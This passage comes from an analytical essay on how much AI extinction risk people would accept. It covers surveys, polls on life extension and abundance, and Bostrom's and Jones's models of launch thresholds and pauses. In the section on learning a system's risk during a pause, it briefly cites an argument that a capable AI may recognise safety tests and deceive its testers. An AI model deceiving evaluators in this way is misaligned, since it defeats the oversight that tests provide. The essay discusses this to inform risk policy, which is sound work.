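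Newer estimates are even higher. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that, in a joint study with MIT researchers, 272 AI experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. That is about 2% a year, nearly 80 times the yearly rate implied by a 2% risk by 2100. But the experts may have had milder catastrophes in mind, since they also described AI as a severe threat to the financial and information technology sectors. A collapse of the banking system would be a catastrophe, but far less severe than the death of billions, so it would be a mistake to multiply Noetel's 4,000 by 80.

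MIT Sloan describes the catastrophic risks in this study as far above standard tolerability thresholds, the limits that regulators and engineers use to decide which dangers are acceptable. Both these limits and the aviation standard differ from acceptance thresholds in an important way.

### Why a standard and a gamble give different numbers

The same Australians seem to have answered the two kinds of question very differently. A system that might kill everyone would cause no more than 150 deaths a year on average only if its yearly chance of doing so were below about 1 in 50 million. Yet half the sample did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample expected AI to be as safe as flying and also did not refuse the 1% risk.

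These people's answers may be consistent. When asked what safety standard AI should meet, they can ask for more safety without giving anything up, and they may assume that they will get the benefits of AI either way. In a gamble, they have to give up the benefits if they refuse the risk. Someone might demand near-perfect safety from an airline and still agree to an operation with a 2% risk of death if they would otherwise die within a year.

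Standards also depend on how safe a technology can be at a reasonable cost. Engineers often have to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may have to reduce it further even when it is already tolerable. Under American guidance, catastrophic failures of airliners should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the American bridge code, engineers aim for a chance of failure of about 1 in 4,300 over 75 years. The standards probably differ because engineers have different ways of making planes and bridges safer, at different costs, and not because people value their lives less on a bridge than in the air.

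An aviation standard also has to be strict because people fly so often. Noetel's figures imply about 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year. If each carried a 1% risk of death, flying would kill 45 million people a year. The risk from a one-time decision to build superintelligence would not accumulate in this way, unless every new system posed the same risk again.

People who chose the aviation standard may have meant that AI should have independent inspectors, published accident reports and strict licensing, as aviation does. Few people know that the risk of a flight is 1 in 30 million, so they may not have had a number in mind. Nine in ten respondents said that measures such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust in AI. Other people who chose the aviation standard may have been thinking of everyday failures, such as a chatbot that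 gives dangerous medical advice.

The 94% figure is good evidence that Australians want strict safety rules, but it is weak evidence of which gambles they would accept. It doesn't show that 94% would reject superintelligence at a risk of 1 in a million if the alternative were a world without its benefits. The question about the gamble, in which only half refused a 1% risk, is much closer to that choice.

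### A forum poll with a median of 1%

In at least one informal poll, the pollster asked directly for the lowest p(doom) at which developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be unacceptable. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work that people can do. The respondents were users of an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and their median answer was 1%.

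Only five to seven people answered, so we can't conclude much about effective altruists, let alone anyone else. If six people answered and they were a random sample of forum users, we could be fairly confident only that the median for all users lay between the lowest and highest answers. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as doom, and most of those who answered an earlier question in the poll did not count peaceful disempowerment.

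The range was very wide because one respondent answered 80%. This person mostly expected a fairly mild form of disempowerment and thought AI systems in control would still help end poverty, factory farming and ageing. They also feared that a pause before AGI might become permanent and prevent humanity from settling other planets. Even so, they wanted to pause once AGI existed, to make the next step safer. Someone could therefore accept an 80% risk of this kind of doom but only a far lower risk of extinction.

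The pollster suggested that respondents consider several things, including how good the future would be without doom, whether people alive today might live indefinitely, and how much safer a pause could make AGI. This was more helpful than asking about safety alone, but respondents had to decide the answers themselves, so two people who both chose 1% might have been comparing doom with very different futures.

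One commenter rejected the question, arguing that naming an acceptable p(doom) means saying what share of the world's population you are willing to kill on average. A 0.01% risk of extinction corresponds to about 800,000 expected deaths, and a 10% risk to 800 million. The commenter thought no amount of space travel, immortality or relief from work could make it moral to impose such a risk on everyone else.

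The pollster replied that without AGI, billions of people would die over the coming decades, some from poverty that AGI might have ended, and that an engineered pandemic might kill everyone anyway. The pollster then asked whether the objection was really to one person deciding alone, and whether it would be acceptable for the United Nations to vote for AGI at a 33% risk.

The reply is right that if a 0.01% risk is monstrous because of the expected number of deaths, then the number of deaths AGI is expected to prevent should matter too. But the commenter could answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them, as many people believe. A vote would not fully solve the problem either, because children too young to vote would also bear the risk.

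This poll, the Australian survey and the British gambles all produced a figure of about 1%, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence. People often use 1% as a round number to mean "very small", and the British participants could choose only between widely spaced odds. Each study also used a different bad outcome and a different benefit.

### The dispute over what ordinary people would accept

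Some people who would take a substantial risk themselves expect that many others would too. One such reader argued with the mathematician Olle Häggström in the comments under his essay about Anthropic's leaders, and defended giving priority to people already alive. The reader would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk of extinction and seriously consider 20%, but thought 95% quite extreme. They could not see why most people would reject even a 1% risk when there was so much to gain.

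Häggström disagreed. In his experience, ordinary people would find this kind of calculation crazy, although he admitted his evidence was anecdotal. He added that somebody should at least ask their permission before risking their lives. He also considered it wishful thinking to put the actual risk at 1%, or even 20%, if companies build superintelligence under anything like present conditions.

The reader suggested a study to settle the matter and warned Häggström not to assume he knew how a referendum would turn out. To question his sense of what ordinary people want, they asked whether Donald Trump's two election victories had also clashed with his experience. This is a fair warning about relying on anecdotes, but it isn't evidence that people would accept the gamble.

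The Australian survey counts against the reader's assumption that 1% should be easy to accept, because half the respondents refused it. It also counts against Häggström's view that ordinary people would dismiss such a calculation outright, unless many of the other half were undecided. The survey has no result for the reader's figure of 20%. But if half the public would refuse a 1% risk, a majority could not accept 20% in the same gamble, though a sizeable minority could.

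The reader also imagined a 99% chance that all current and future generations would live good lives of 1,000 years, whereas the survey offered 20 extra years. They had a much bleaker view of a future without superintelligence, seeing a very high risk that humanity would die out within 1,000 years or end up under a dictatorship.

Even so, the reader did not want to take a 20% risk immediately. They liked Bostrom's comparison with a risky but necessary operation, but pointed out that a patient should generally postpone an operation until it is safe. Here they agreed with Häggström and with the 80% of Australians who would wait ten years for a safer system.

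We therefore can't tell from the survey how many people would accept the reader's version of the gamble. Some of the Australians who turned down 20 extra years might change their minds for 1,000. Others might not want to live that long, so the larger offer would hardly raise their threshold.

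## How much do people want what they are offered in return?

Most Americans say they would live forever if they could stay healthy, but only about half, or fewer, say they would welcome a world of material abundance. Some people may therefore refuse to gamble on superintelligence because they don't want what it offers, rather than because of the risk.

### Living forever

The amateur pollster who found that only 6% of Americans call superintelligent AI a good idea also asked about benefits it might bring. In *My hobby*, the pollster reports that 66% would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, 14% would not and 20% were unsure. The offer was very generous because respondents could assume they could change their minds if they got bored.

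Supporters wanted to see their grandchildren grow up, visit every country or never lose anyone they loved. Opponents worried about overpopulation, boredom, defying God and a world in which only the very rich live longer. But the results barely changed when the pollster told respondents to assume that overpopulation and inequality were solved.

The pollster guesses that people's real objection to living forever is a general impression rather than a specific problem. The question's focus on the respondent's own life may also matter. One more person living forever doesn't overcrowd the planet, so solving overpopulation gives that person little reason to change their answer.

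American surveys differ widely in how much support they find for life extension. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) report the strongest support in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, and use it to argue for more research on ageing. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, based on a 2013 telephone survey, reports far less. McKeever (2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey commissioned by National Geographic in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*. Barnett and Helphrey (2021) studied mostly young adults in *Who wants to live forever?*, and Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* gives their main result. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on an advocacy website, reports a YouGov poll.

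| Source | Sample | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donner and colleagues | 1,000 people | Live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely, with a youthful mind and body | 80% chose 120 or longer, including 42% indefinitely |
| *My hobby* | 200 to 500 people | Live forever in perfect health and youth, free to change your mind | 66% yes, 14% no |
| McKeever | 1,000 people | Pause your biological age | 61% yes |
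| Pew Research Center | 2,012 people | Treatments to slow ageing and live to at least 120 | 38% yes, 56% no |
| Futurism | About 900 people | A pill to live forever at your current age | 33% yes, 42% no |
| *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* | About 1,200 people | A longer life, with no promise of health | 19% forever, 42% longer than normal, 23% no longer than normal |

Whether a survey promises good health explains some of the disagreement. Pew Research Center deliberately didn't say how healthy people would be at 120. Donner and colleagues asked the same people about several futures. When only the mind or only the body stayed young, 65% wanted to live no longer than 85, but 70% of these people chose 120 or longer once both stayed young. Comparing the futures side by side may have exaggerated the effect. The gap was much smaller in a second survey of 1,500 people,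 where 74% wanted to reach 120 with guaranteed health and 57% without that guarantee.

The answer options also affect the results. In Donner and colleagues' survey, someone who would like to reach 100 has to choose between 85 and 120, and might choose 120. When Pew Research Center let people name their ideal lifespan, the median was 90 years, and only 9% wanted more than 100. In the YouGov poll, 61% wanted a longer life than normal, but most of them didn't want it to last forever. People who want a longer but finite life can't say so when asked a yes-or-no question about immortality.

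Immortality is probably more attractive when people can choose to end it. Twice as many people accepted it in *My hobby* as in Barnett and Helphrey's study, which apparently didn't promise that people could change their minds. Participants in that study would also have stayed at their current age, which an 80-year-old might well refuse. But 593 of the 911 participants were young adults, so the fixed age probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

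People seem to judge longer lives for everyone much as they judge a longer life for themselves. Pew Research Center found that 41% thought life extension to 120 would be good for society and 51% thought it would be bad, which is slightly more favourable than their answers about their own lives. In *My hobby*, 35% said that extending healthy, youthful life should be a top priority for humanity, and 35% said it should not. But someone who wants much longer lives for everyone could still say no because they put reducing poverty first.

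Some people may think lifespans in a society can get too long. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 Britons chose between possible worlds. They preferred a world of 2 million people who live to 100 to one of 64 million who live to 75, by 69% to 31%. But the preference for longer lives over more people began to reverse at 150 years.

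Results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill of eternal youth, and only 29% wrote "forever" when offered the pill. In a second study covering 27 countries, the median with the pill was 250 years in the United States but 100 in Singapore and India. The American median had been 150 in the first study, so the figures for single countries are not very reliable.

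A much larger survey, of 2,003 adults in Singapore, found even less interest (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*). Even if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever, about 65% wanted to live between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted to live more than 120.

### Cures and the price of healthy years

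People seem to want good health more than a long life. In the National Geographic survey, 64% would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed they would never decline physically or mentally. This may help explain why half of Australians turned down 20 more years of life at a 1% risk of catastrophe. If they weren't promised good health, some may have imagined spending those years in a nursing home.

Cures for disease are popular, but people may expect to get many of them without superintelligence. In 2013, 69% of Americans told Pew Research Center they expected a cure for most forms of cancer by 2050. For someone who expects a cure anyway, superintelligence would only bring it sooner. This makes the alternative more valuable in the threshold formula, so the person should accept less risk.

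Many people would also give up little for more healthy years. McKeever reports that a third of Americans would give up alcohol for a safe treatment that added ten healthy years, but only 16% would delay retirement, 13% would give up their car and 9% would leave their relationship. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. Respondents may have picked only the easiest sacrifices, so these figures could be too low. Even so, they cast some doubt on calculations that assume people place a high value on every added year.

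Many people are also cautious about physical risks. After learning that longevity treatments might cause cancer or uncontrolled cell growth, 48% of Americans in the same survey wanted clinical trials to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

People who want to live longer aren't necessarily more willing to use the means of doing so. In Singapore, Rosenthal and colleagues found no relationship between how long people wanted to live and whether they would take medicines to optimise their health. Belief that the medicines would work was by far the strongest predictor of willingness to take them. However, the description of the medicines didn't mention longer life, so many respondents may not have connected the two.

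### Material abundance

The pollster in *My hobby* expected at least 80% of Americans to support a world without scarcity, and tried three descriptions of it. In one, everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still enjoy a high quality of life, while robots did the work nobody wanted to do. Only 51% thought this would make the world better, and 25% were opposed.

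The pollster suspected that the robots had reminded people of lost jobs, so in a new version the goods appeared by magic and nobody else had to lose anything. Support fell to 38%, and opposition rose to 34%. The pollster then asked, without mentioning magic, whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much, after inflation. 39% were in favour and 19% were against.

With a few hundred respondents per question, the difference between 38% and 39% could easily be chance, but the fall from 51% to 38% is probably real. The tenfold income was more popular than its 39% suggests, because 42% of respondents took neither side. About two-thirds of those who took a side were in favour, the same share as for the robots, compared with just over half for the magic.

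Other futuristic offers got similar results in the pollster's surveys. Respondents favoured better cognitive abilities for everyone by 42% to 19%, and settling space by 37% to 16%. But more people opposed than supported a cheap, painless and safe way to change one's appearance at will.

### Why isn't abundance more popular?

People may reject abundance because they don't believe it is possible. People who want life extension also seem more likely to believe in it. Among Americans who wanted treatments to live to 120, 39% expected the average person to live that long by 2050, compared with 16% of those who didn't. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, committed supporters of life extension rated its likelihood at about 90 on average, while students rated it at about 40. But hope may also make people more optimistic about what science can do. Disbelief also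 can't be the whole explanation, because living forever is at least as hard to believe in as a tenfold income, and far more people wanted it.

Suspicion of a catch may explain part of the gap. Psychologists have found that overly generous offers lead people to imagine hidden drawbacks, known as phantom costs. RNZ's *Too good to be true?* describes ten experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. When the researchers offered people money to eat a cookie, some suspected that it was poisoned or that somebody had spat on it. Very high wages can make a job less attractive for the same reason, according to the British Psychological Society's *Overly good deals put us off*.

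An explanation can remove the suspicion. Scientific American reports that people became more willing to take unusually cheap flights after learning that the seats were very uncomfortable. Robots would at least explain where the abundance came from, which magic would not, and this fits the drop in support. Immortality was popular without any explanation, but respondents knew they could back out if they found a catch. The descriptions of abundance apparently didn't include that option.

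If this is right, it is especially hard to persuade people to accept a risk in return for the benefits of superintelligence. People who are generally distrustful imagine more phantom costs, and most Australians don't trust technology companies to make AI safe. But the experiments involved cookies, flights and wages, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to the future of civilisation.

Another possible explanation is that people find meaning in work and don't want to lose it. This may explain some of the opposition to the other versions, since opposition was lowest for the tenfold income, which doesn't mention giving up work. But the tenfold income also had 12 points less support than the robots, so concern about work can't explain the lack of enthusiasm. Few Americans in the National Geographic survey would delay retirement for ten healthy years, which doesn't suggest that they are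 eager to keep working. However, only 13% would give up their current career, perhaps because they need the income.

There is little evidence that concern for others explains these answers. The magic version, which specified that nobody else would lose anything, was the least popular of the three. Respondents could still have worried about what unlimited free time would do to other people. Some may have expected prices to rise tenfold along with income, even though the question ruled this out.

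Many people may not want as much of a good thing as possible. Hornsey and colleagues asked participants to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100, and the averages were mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness with no sadness at all. Their ideals for society, such as its levels of freedom and technological advance, also averaged well below the maximum. People with such ideals might still prefer a utopia to the present, but a more extravagant utopia wouldn't necessarily persuade them to accept a higher risk.

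### How doubts about the prize change the answer

A voter who values utopia at 100, the present at 40 and extinction at zero has a threshold of 60%, but only if utopia is certain to follow unless everyone dies. The formula gives lower thresholds if the voter suspects that humanity might survive and still not get the utopia:

| Chance of utopia if humanity survives | Value of life without utopia | Threshold |
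|---|---|---|
| Certain | Not needed | 60% |
| 1 in 2 | 40 (same as today) | 43% |
| 1 in 2 | 10 (much worse than today) | 27% |
| 1 in 3 | 10 (much worse than today) | 0% |

Doubting the promise alone lowers the threshold only moderately if survivors would at worst live as they do now. But someone who expects a few companies to keep the benefits and leave everyone else poorer may refuse at any odds. The voter in the last row would turn down a risk of 1 in a million, even though they consider extinction exactly as bad as the voter in the first row does. People who believe the promise but don't want what it offers may also refuse at any odds. We can learn almost nothing from these refusals about how much people fear an AI takeover.

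Dislike of the benefits probably doesn't explain all the refusals. If Australians felt the same way about immortality as the Americans in *My hobby*, at least 16% of them would want to live forever but refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe for 20 extra years. Pollsters could find out who objects to the risk by first offering the same benefits without it, since anyone who still refused would be rejecting the benefits themselves.

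## Could accepting a high risk make sense for someone alive today?

Accepting a high risk could make sense for someone who wants to live for centuries and could only do so with the help of superintelligence. By one calculation, such a person should accept up to a 97% risk of death if the alternative is never having superintelligence. The highest risk they should accept is much lower if they can wait for a safer system, and lower still if they also care whether humanity outlives them.

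### Where the 97% comes from

The calculation quantifies Nick Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery for a fatal condition. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in the patient's position, since 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on particular people, in this case those who already exist.

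Bostrom assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

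If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability p, people can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 more years on average. This is more than 40 years as long as

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This is the threshold formula with each outcome valued in years of life and death valued at zero. At a 10% risk, a launch would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,260.

The threshold is so high because the potential benefit is very large. The threshold falls to 33% if the benefit is only 20 extra years of life, as in the Australian survey, or to 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

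In Bostrom's model, a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, if the assumptions hold. He does not claim that people should accept such a risk. When a reader took the paper that way, he replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows the risk to be "acceptable". The model leaves out, for example, how the benefits are distributed and whether the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first.

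Most people probably value the first extra years of life more than later ones. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He therefore borrows a curve from health economics on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

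Impatience makes a much bigger difference. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, as in one of Bostrom's fuller models, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice falls to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. So even someone who wants a very long life and cares about nobody else could refuse a 50% risk.

### From whether to when

A patient who can postpone an operation has to decide when to have it as well as whether. In Bostrom's next model, researchers make the system safer while people wait, but some people die before the launch. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save no more life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for that date gives the risk at which to launch:

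(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate today (2.5%, from a life expectancy of 40 years), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which the danger shrinks.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses almost the same rule, but counts only the yearly risk of human extinction as a reason not to wait. Bostrom counts each person's yearly risk of dying from any cause, which is far higher. If the danger from AI shrinks by 10% a year, the highest risk worth taking is about 1% with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, and about 19% with Bostrom's death rate. Much of the dispute about his paper is over this substitution. People who think extinction is far worse than everyone dying at different times and leaving descendants will not accept it.

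The formula gives these results for different starting risks:

| Danger shrinks each year by | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

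The best wait is short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done. It can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. For example, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, people should launch after nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting 50 years would reduce it to about 4%, but in the model 71% of the people alive today would die first.

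The waits in the table are probably too short even for someone who shares Bostrom's values. The model assumes a 2.5% annual death rate from the start, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. A person with 40 years left faces most of their risk of death near the end. With a death rate of 0.8% and a danger that shrinks by 10% a year, people should keep waiting until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. That threshold would rise as they aged. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so they would gain almost no safety from an immediate launch.

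Other changes to the model matter less. If the danger starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, 3% discounting lengthens the wait from 9 years to 11. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as today, the wait falls to 7 years. Even if life would be a million times better, people should wait more than three years, because a better future also gives them more reason to make sure they reach it.

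In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from the time between its completion and its release. He expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the finished system and use it in their work. If so, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, a policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

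During the pause, people could also learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom considers seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The estimated risk is 50% before any test. One pass would lower it to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. People would therefore do better to choose a launch date based on the results than to fix one in advance.

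The burst of safety progress and the reliability of the tests are both assumptions, and the second is especially doubtful. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that a system clever enough to recognise a test may deceive the people testing it. A pass would then be weak evidence of safety, and most misleading for the most dangerous systems.

### When the prize is wealth

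Economists have asked how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. Their answers depend mainly on how quickly extra money stops making life better.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Both numbers are invented, but he also uses a real estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. In his example, they should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

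If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount (log utility) and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, people should run the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times as rich and would have accepted a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. If each doubling instead improves life only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start under either assumption.

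In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, and AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones finds these thresholds:

| What AI brings if all goes well | Each doubling improves life about equally | Each doubling improves life half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 5% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |
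| Unlimited wealth | 93% | 7% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% |

In the right-hand column, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7% because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. On a scale where death is 0, Jones values life today at 6 and life with unlimited wealth at 7. Under the threshold formula, the maximum acceptable risk would then be one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth would bring some of the improvement anyway, which halves the threshold to 7%.

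A ceiling on the value of wealth does not limit the value of a longer life, so halving the death rate raises the threshold for acceptable extinction risk several times over. This is also why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. Such a ceiling seems realistic, given that people in nine countries and regions chose ideal levels of happiness and freedom well below the maximum. If so, someone who does not want a much longer life has little reason to accept a high risk of extinction, however rich AI might make them.

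*The Economics of p(doom)* reports a far lower threshold for a representative individual choosing whether to build AI that would raise growth to 30% a year without making lives longer. With 3% discounting and the same ceiling on wealth, this person would build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below about 1 in 100,000. If the danger instead kept growing with the economy, they would prefer never to build it. With log utility, they would accept an immediate risk of up to 45%.

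The figure of 1 in 100,000 deserves little weight. It corresponds to starting consumption about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. In the model, life today is then within about 0.002% of the best that any amount of wealth could offer, so growth can add almost nothing. People would also have to value a year of life at about 47,000 times their yearly consumption. For the average American that is nearly $2 billion, compared with $250,000 in Jones's model. In the version with log utility, a year of life is worth about 11 times yearly consumption, which is much closer to Jones's six.

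Another of the paper's results contradicts this threshold. According to that result, the same cautious individual would accept a 30% risk of immediate extinction and a further 30% risk later, provided the later danger is at least 1,785 years away. But someone who refuses any immediate risk above 1 in 100,000 would refuse the immediate 30% risk, however far away the later danger was.

### Future generations and the end of humanity

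All of Bostrom's thresholds leave out people who have not been born. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion more people could live on Earth. If we count them all, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to losing 10 billion lives on average.

Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work. He told critics online that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics, but that examining one part of a complicated question at a time can be useful. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. This is a fair defence of studying the view, but it gives no reason to act on it alone.

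Counting future people can also raise the threshold. In Jones's second model, which includes them, giving the future more weight lowers the threshold for unlimited wealth with the ceiling from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%, because future people live longer too and there are more of them at any time. The 91% depends on a discount rate chosen so that the future counts about eleven times as much with AI as without it. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. Anyone who thinks a larger population cannot make up for the risk of extinction will reject both figures.

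Some opponents of accepting a high risk prefer not to base their case on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that appealing to future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments cannot demand. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Häggström considers the appeal unnecessary, since the same AI threatens everyone we love now.

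People alive today may also care about more than their own lifespans. A grandmother might refuse a gamble that is good for her because her grandson has 70 years to lose. Bostrom replies that the grandson may want AI developed sooner for her sake, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. That may be true of the timing, but wanting humanity to continue gives people of every age a reason to avoid extinction, and this reason doesn't cancel out.

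We can estimate how strong this wish would have to be. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as X more years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive without superintelligence. Their threshold in Bostrom's simple model becomes

(1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + X)

If X is 1,400, the threshold falls from 97% to 49%, and if X is 14,000, it falls to 9%. Someone with 40 years left would refuse a 1% risk for the 20 extra years in the Australian survey if X were more than 1,940. A person who would give up their own life to save humanity could easily have an X that high, or find it absurd to express the value in years.

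People disagree about whether many feel this strongly. In an online debate about Bostrom's paper, one side cited falling birth rates as evidence that people care little about posterity, while the other cited climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste as evidence that they do care. Neither is good evidence of how people feel about extinction. Someone might choose to have no children and do little for people in the year 2500, yet be horrified at the thought that no one would be alive then.

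One critic challenged Bostrom's gamble by comparing it to a deal that kills 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. If the victims are chosen at random, everyone's life expectancy is the same as in the gamble at a 97% risk. The deal sounds monstrous, but it is better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people on purpose may be worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, and that the deal would leave people extremely unequal. Both differences are real, but neither makes human extinction less bad. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people don't consider these equivalent and might accept only a lower risk.

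### Is waiting a realistic option?

A risk threshold calculated for a now-or-never choice is irrelevant to anyone who can get the same benefits later at a lower risk. Jones accepts this, and says that calculations like his apply once further delay no longer makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and corrected code published in 2025 shows that some pauses are worthwhile.

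Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. If it cut the death rate to a tenth of Bostrom's figure, and the danger of AI still shrank by 10% a year, then under his rule people should wait to launch until the risk fell below 2%, rather than launching at 19%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough, or even the firm prospect of one, could justify a delay of decades. He considers this scenario more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

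His main reply is that pauses may go badly in practice. A national ban could push development into secret military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that progress afterwards would be sudden and more dangerous. A worldwide ban might need oppressive enforcement, or might never end. He is more favourable to a leading company using its head start to pause for safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He doesn't say how likely these problems are, and they are a better argument for planning a pause carefully than for not pausing.

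Someone who would accept a high risk as a last resort could also be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it. In the log-utility version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, the individual who accepts a risk of up to 45% would also give up 87.5% of their consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for a 1% risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In his main scenario, the United States should spend about 16% of its output each year for a decade to reduce the risk, even if nobody cares about future generations. A selfish person with a high threshold would therefore have good reason to object to a careless launch.

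### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but nobody has asked humanity for permission to take the risk with AI. To make this point, Häggström imagines a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge begins to open ahead, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release the AI model GPT-5, though the driver asked his passengers first.

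In the example, the driver takes a bad gamble and does so without the passengers' permission. Only the lack of permission counts against Bostrom, since a purely selfish calculation would also reject the jump: five minutes is about one four-millionth of 40 years. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, but the driver should still ask the passengers, especially since the others are healthy.

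It is less clear how eight billion people could give consent than how one patient could. Häggström accepts that almost no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, as patients do over their own treatment. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition is met at present.

A defender of high risks could answer that delay is also imposed without consent. Someone dying of cancer has not agreed to wait for a safer system. In Bostrom's model, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should therefore favor launching sooner. But people who think killing is worse than failing to save would require much stronger permission for launching a system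 that may be lethal than for waiting.

Consent would also have to cover more than a single release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his own threshold, which he calls his Faust parameter, at 2%. He doesn't think an extinction risk below that is a good enough reason to stop AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a number separately to each new model from each company. At 2% per release, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Häggström doesn't give an exact threshold of his own, but says it is well below the current risk, which he puts in the tens of percent.

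### What the calculations can say about actual people

The models derive thresholds from a given set of values but don't measure who holds those values. Four in five Australians would accept a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe means extinction and success brings 1,400 more years, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,330 years. Delaying gives about 1,295 years, even at today's death rate, because nearly 8% of people would die while waiting. The delay is therefore the worse choice on Bostrom's values, so the Australians who would accept it probably have other values or imagined a much smaller benefit.

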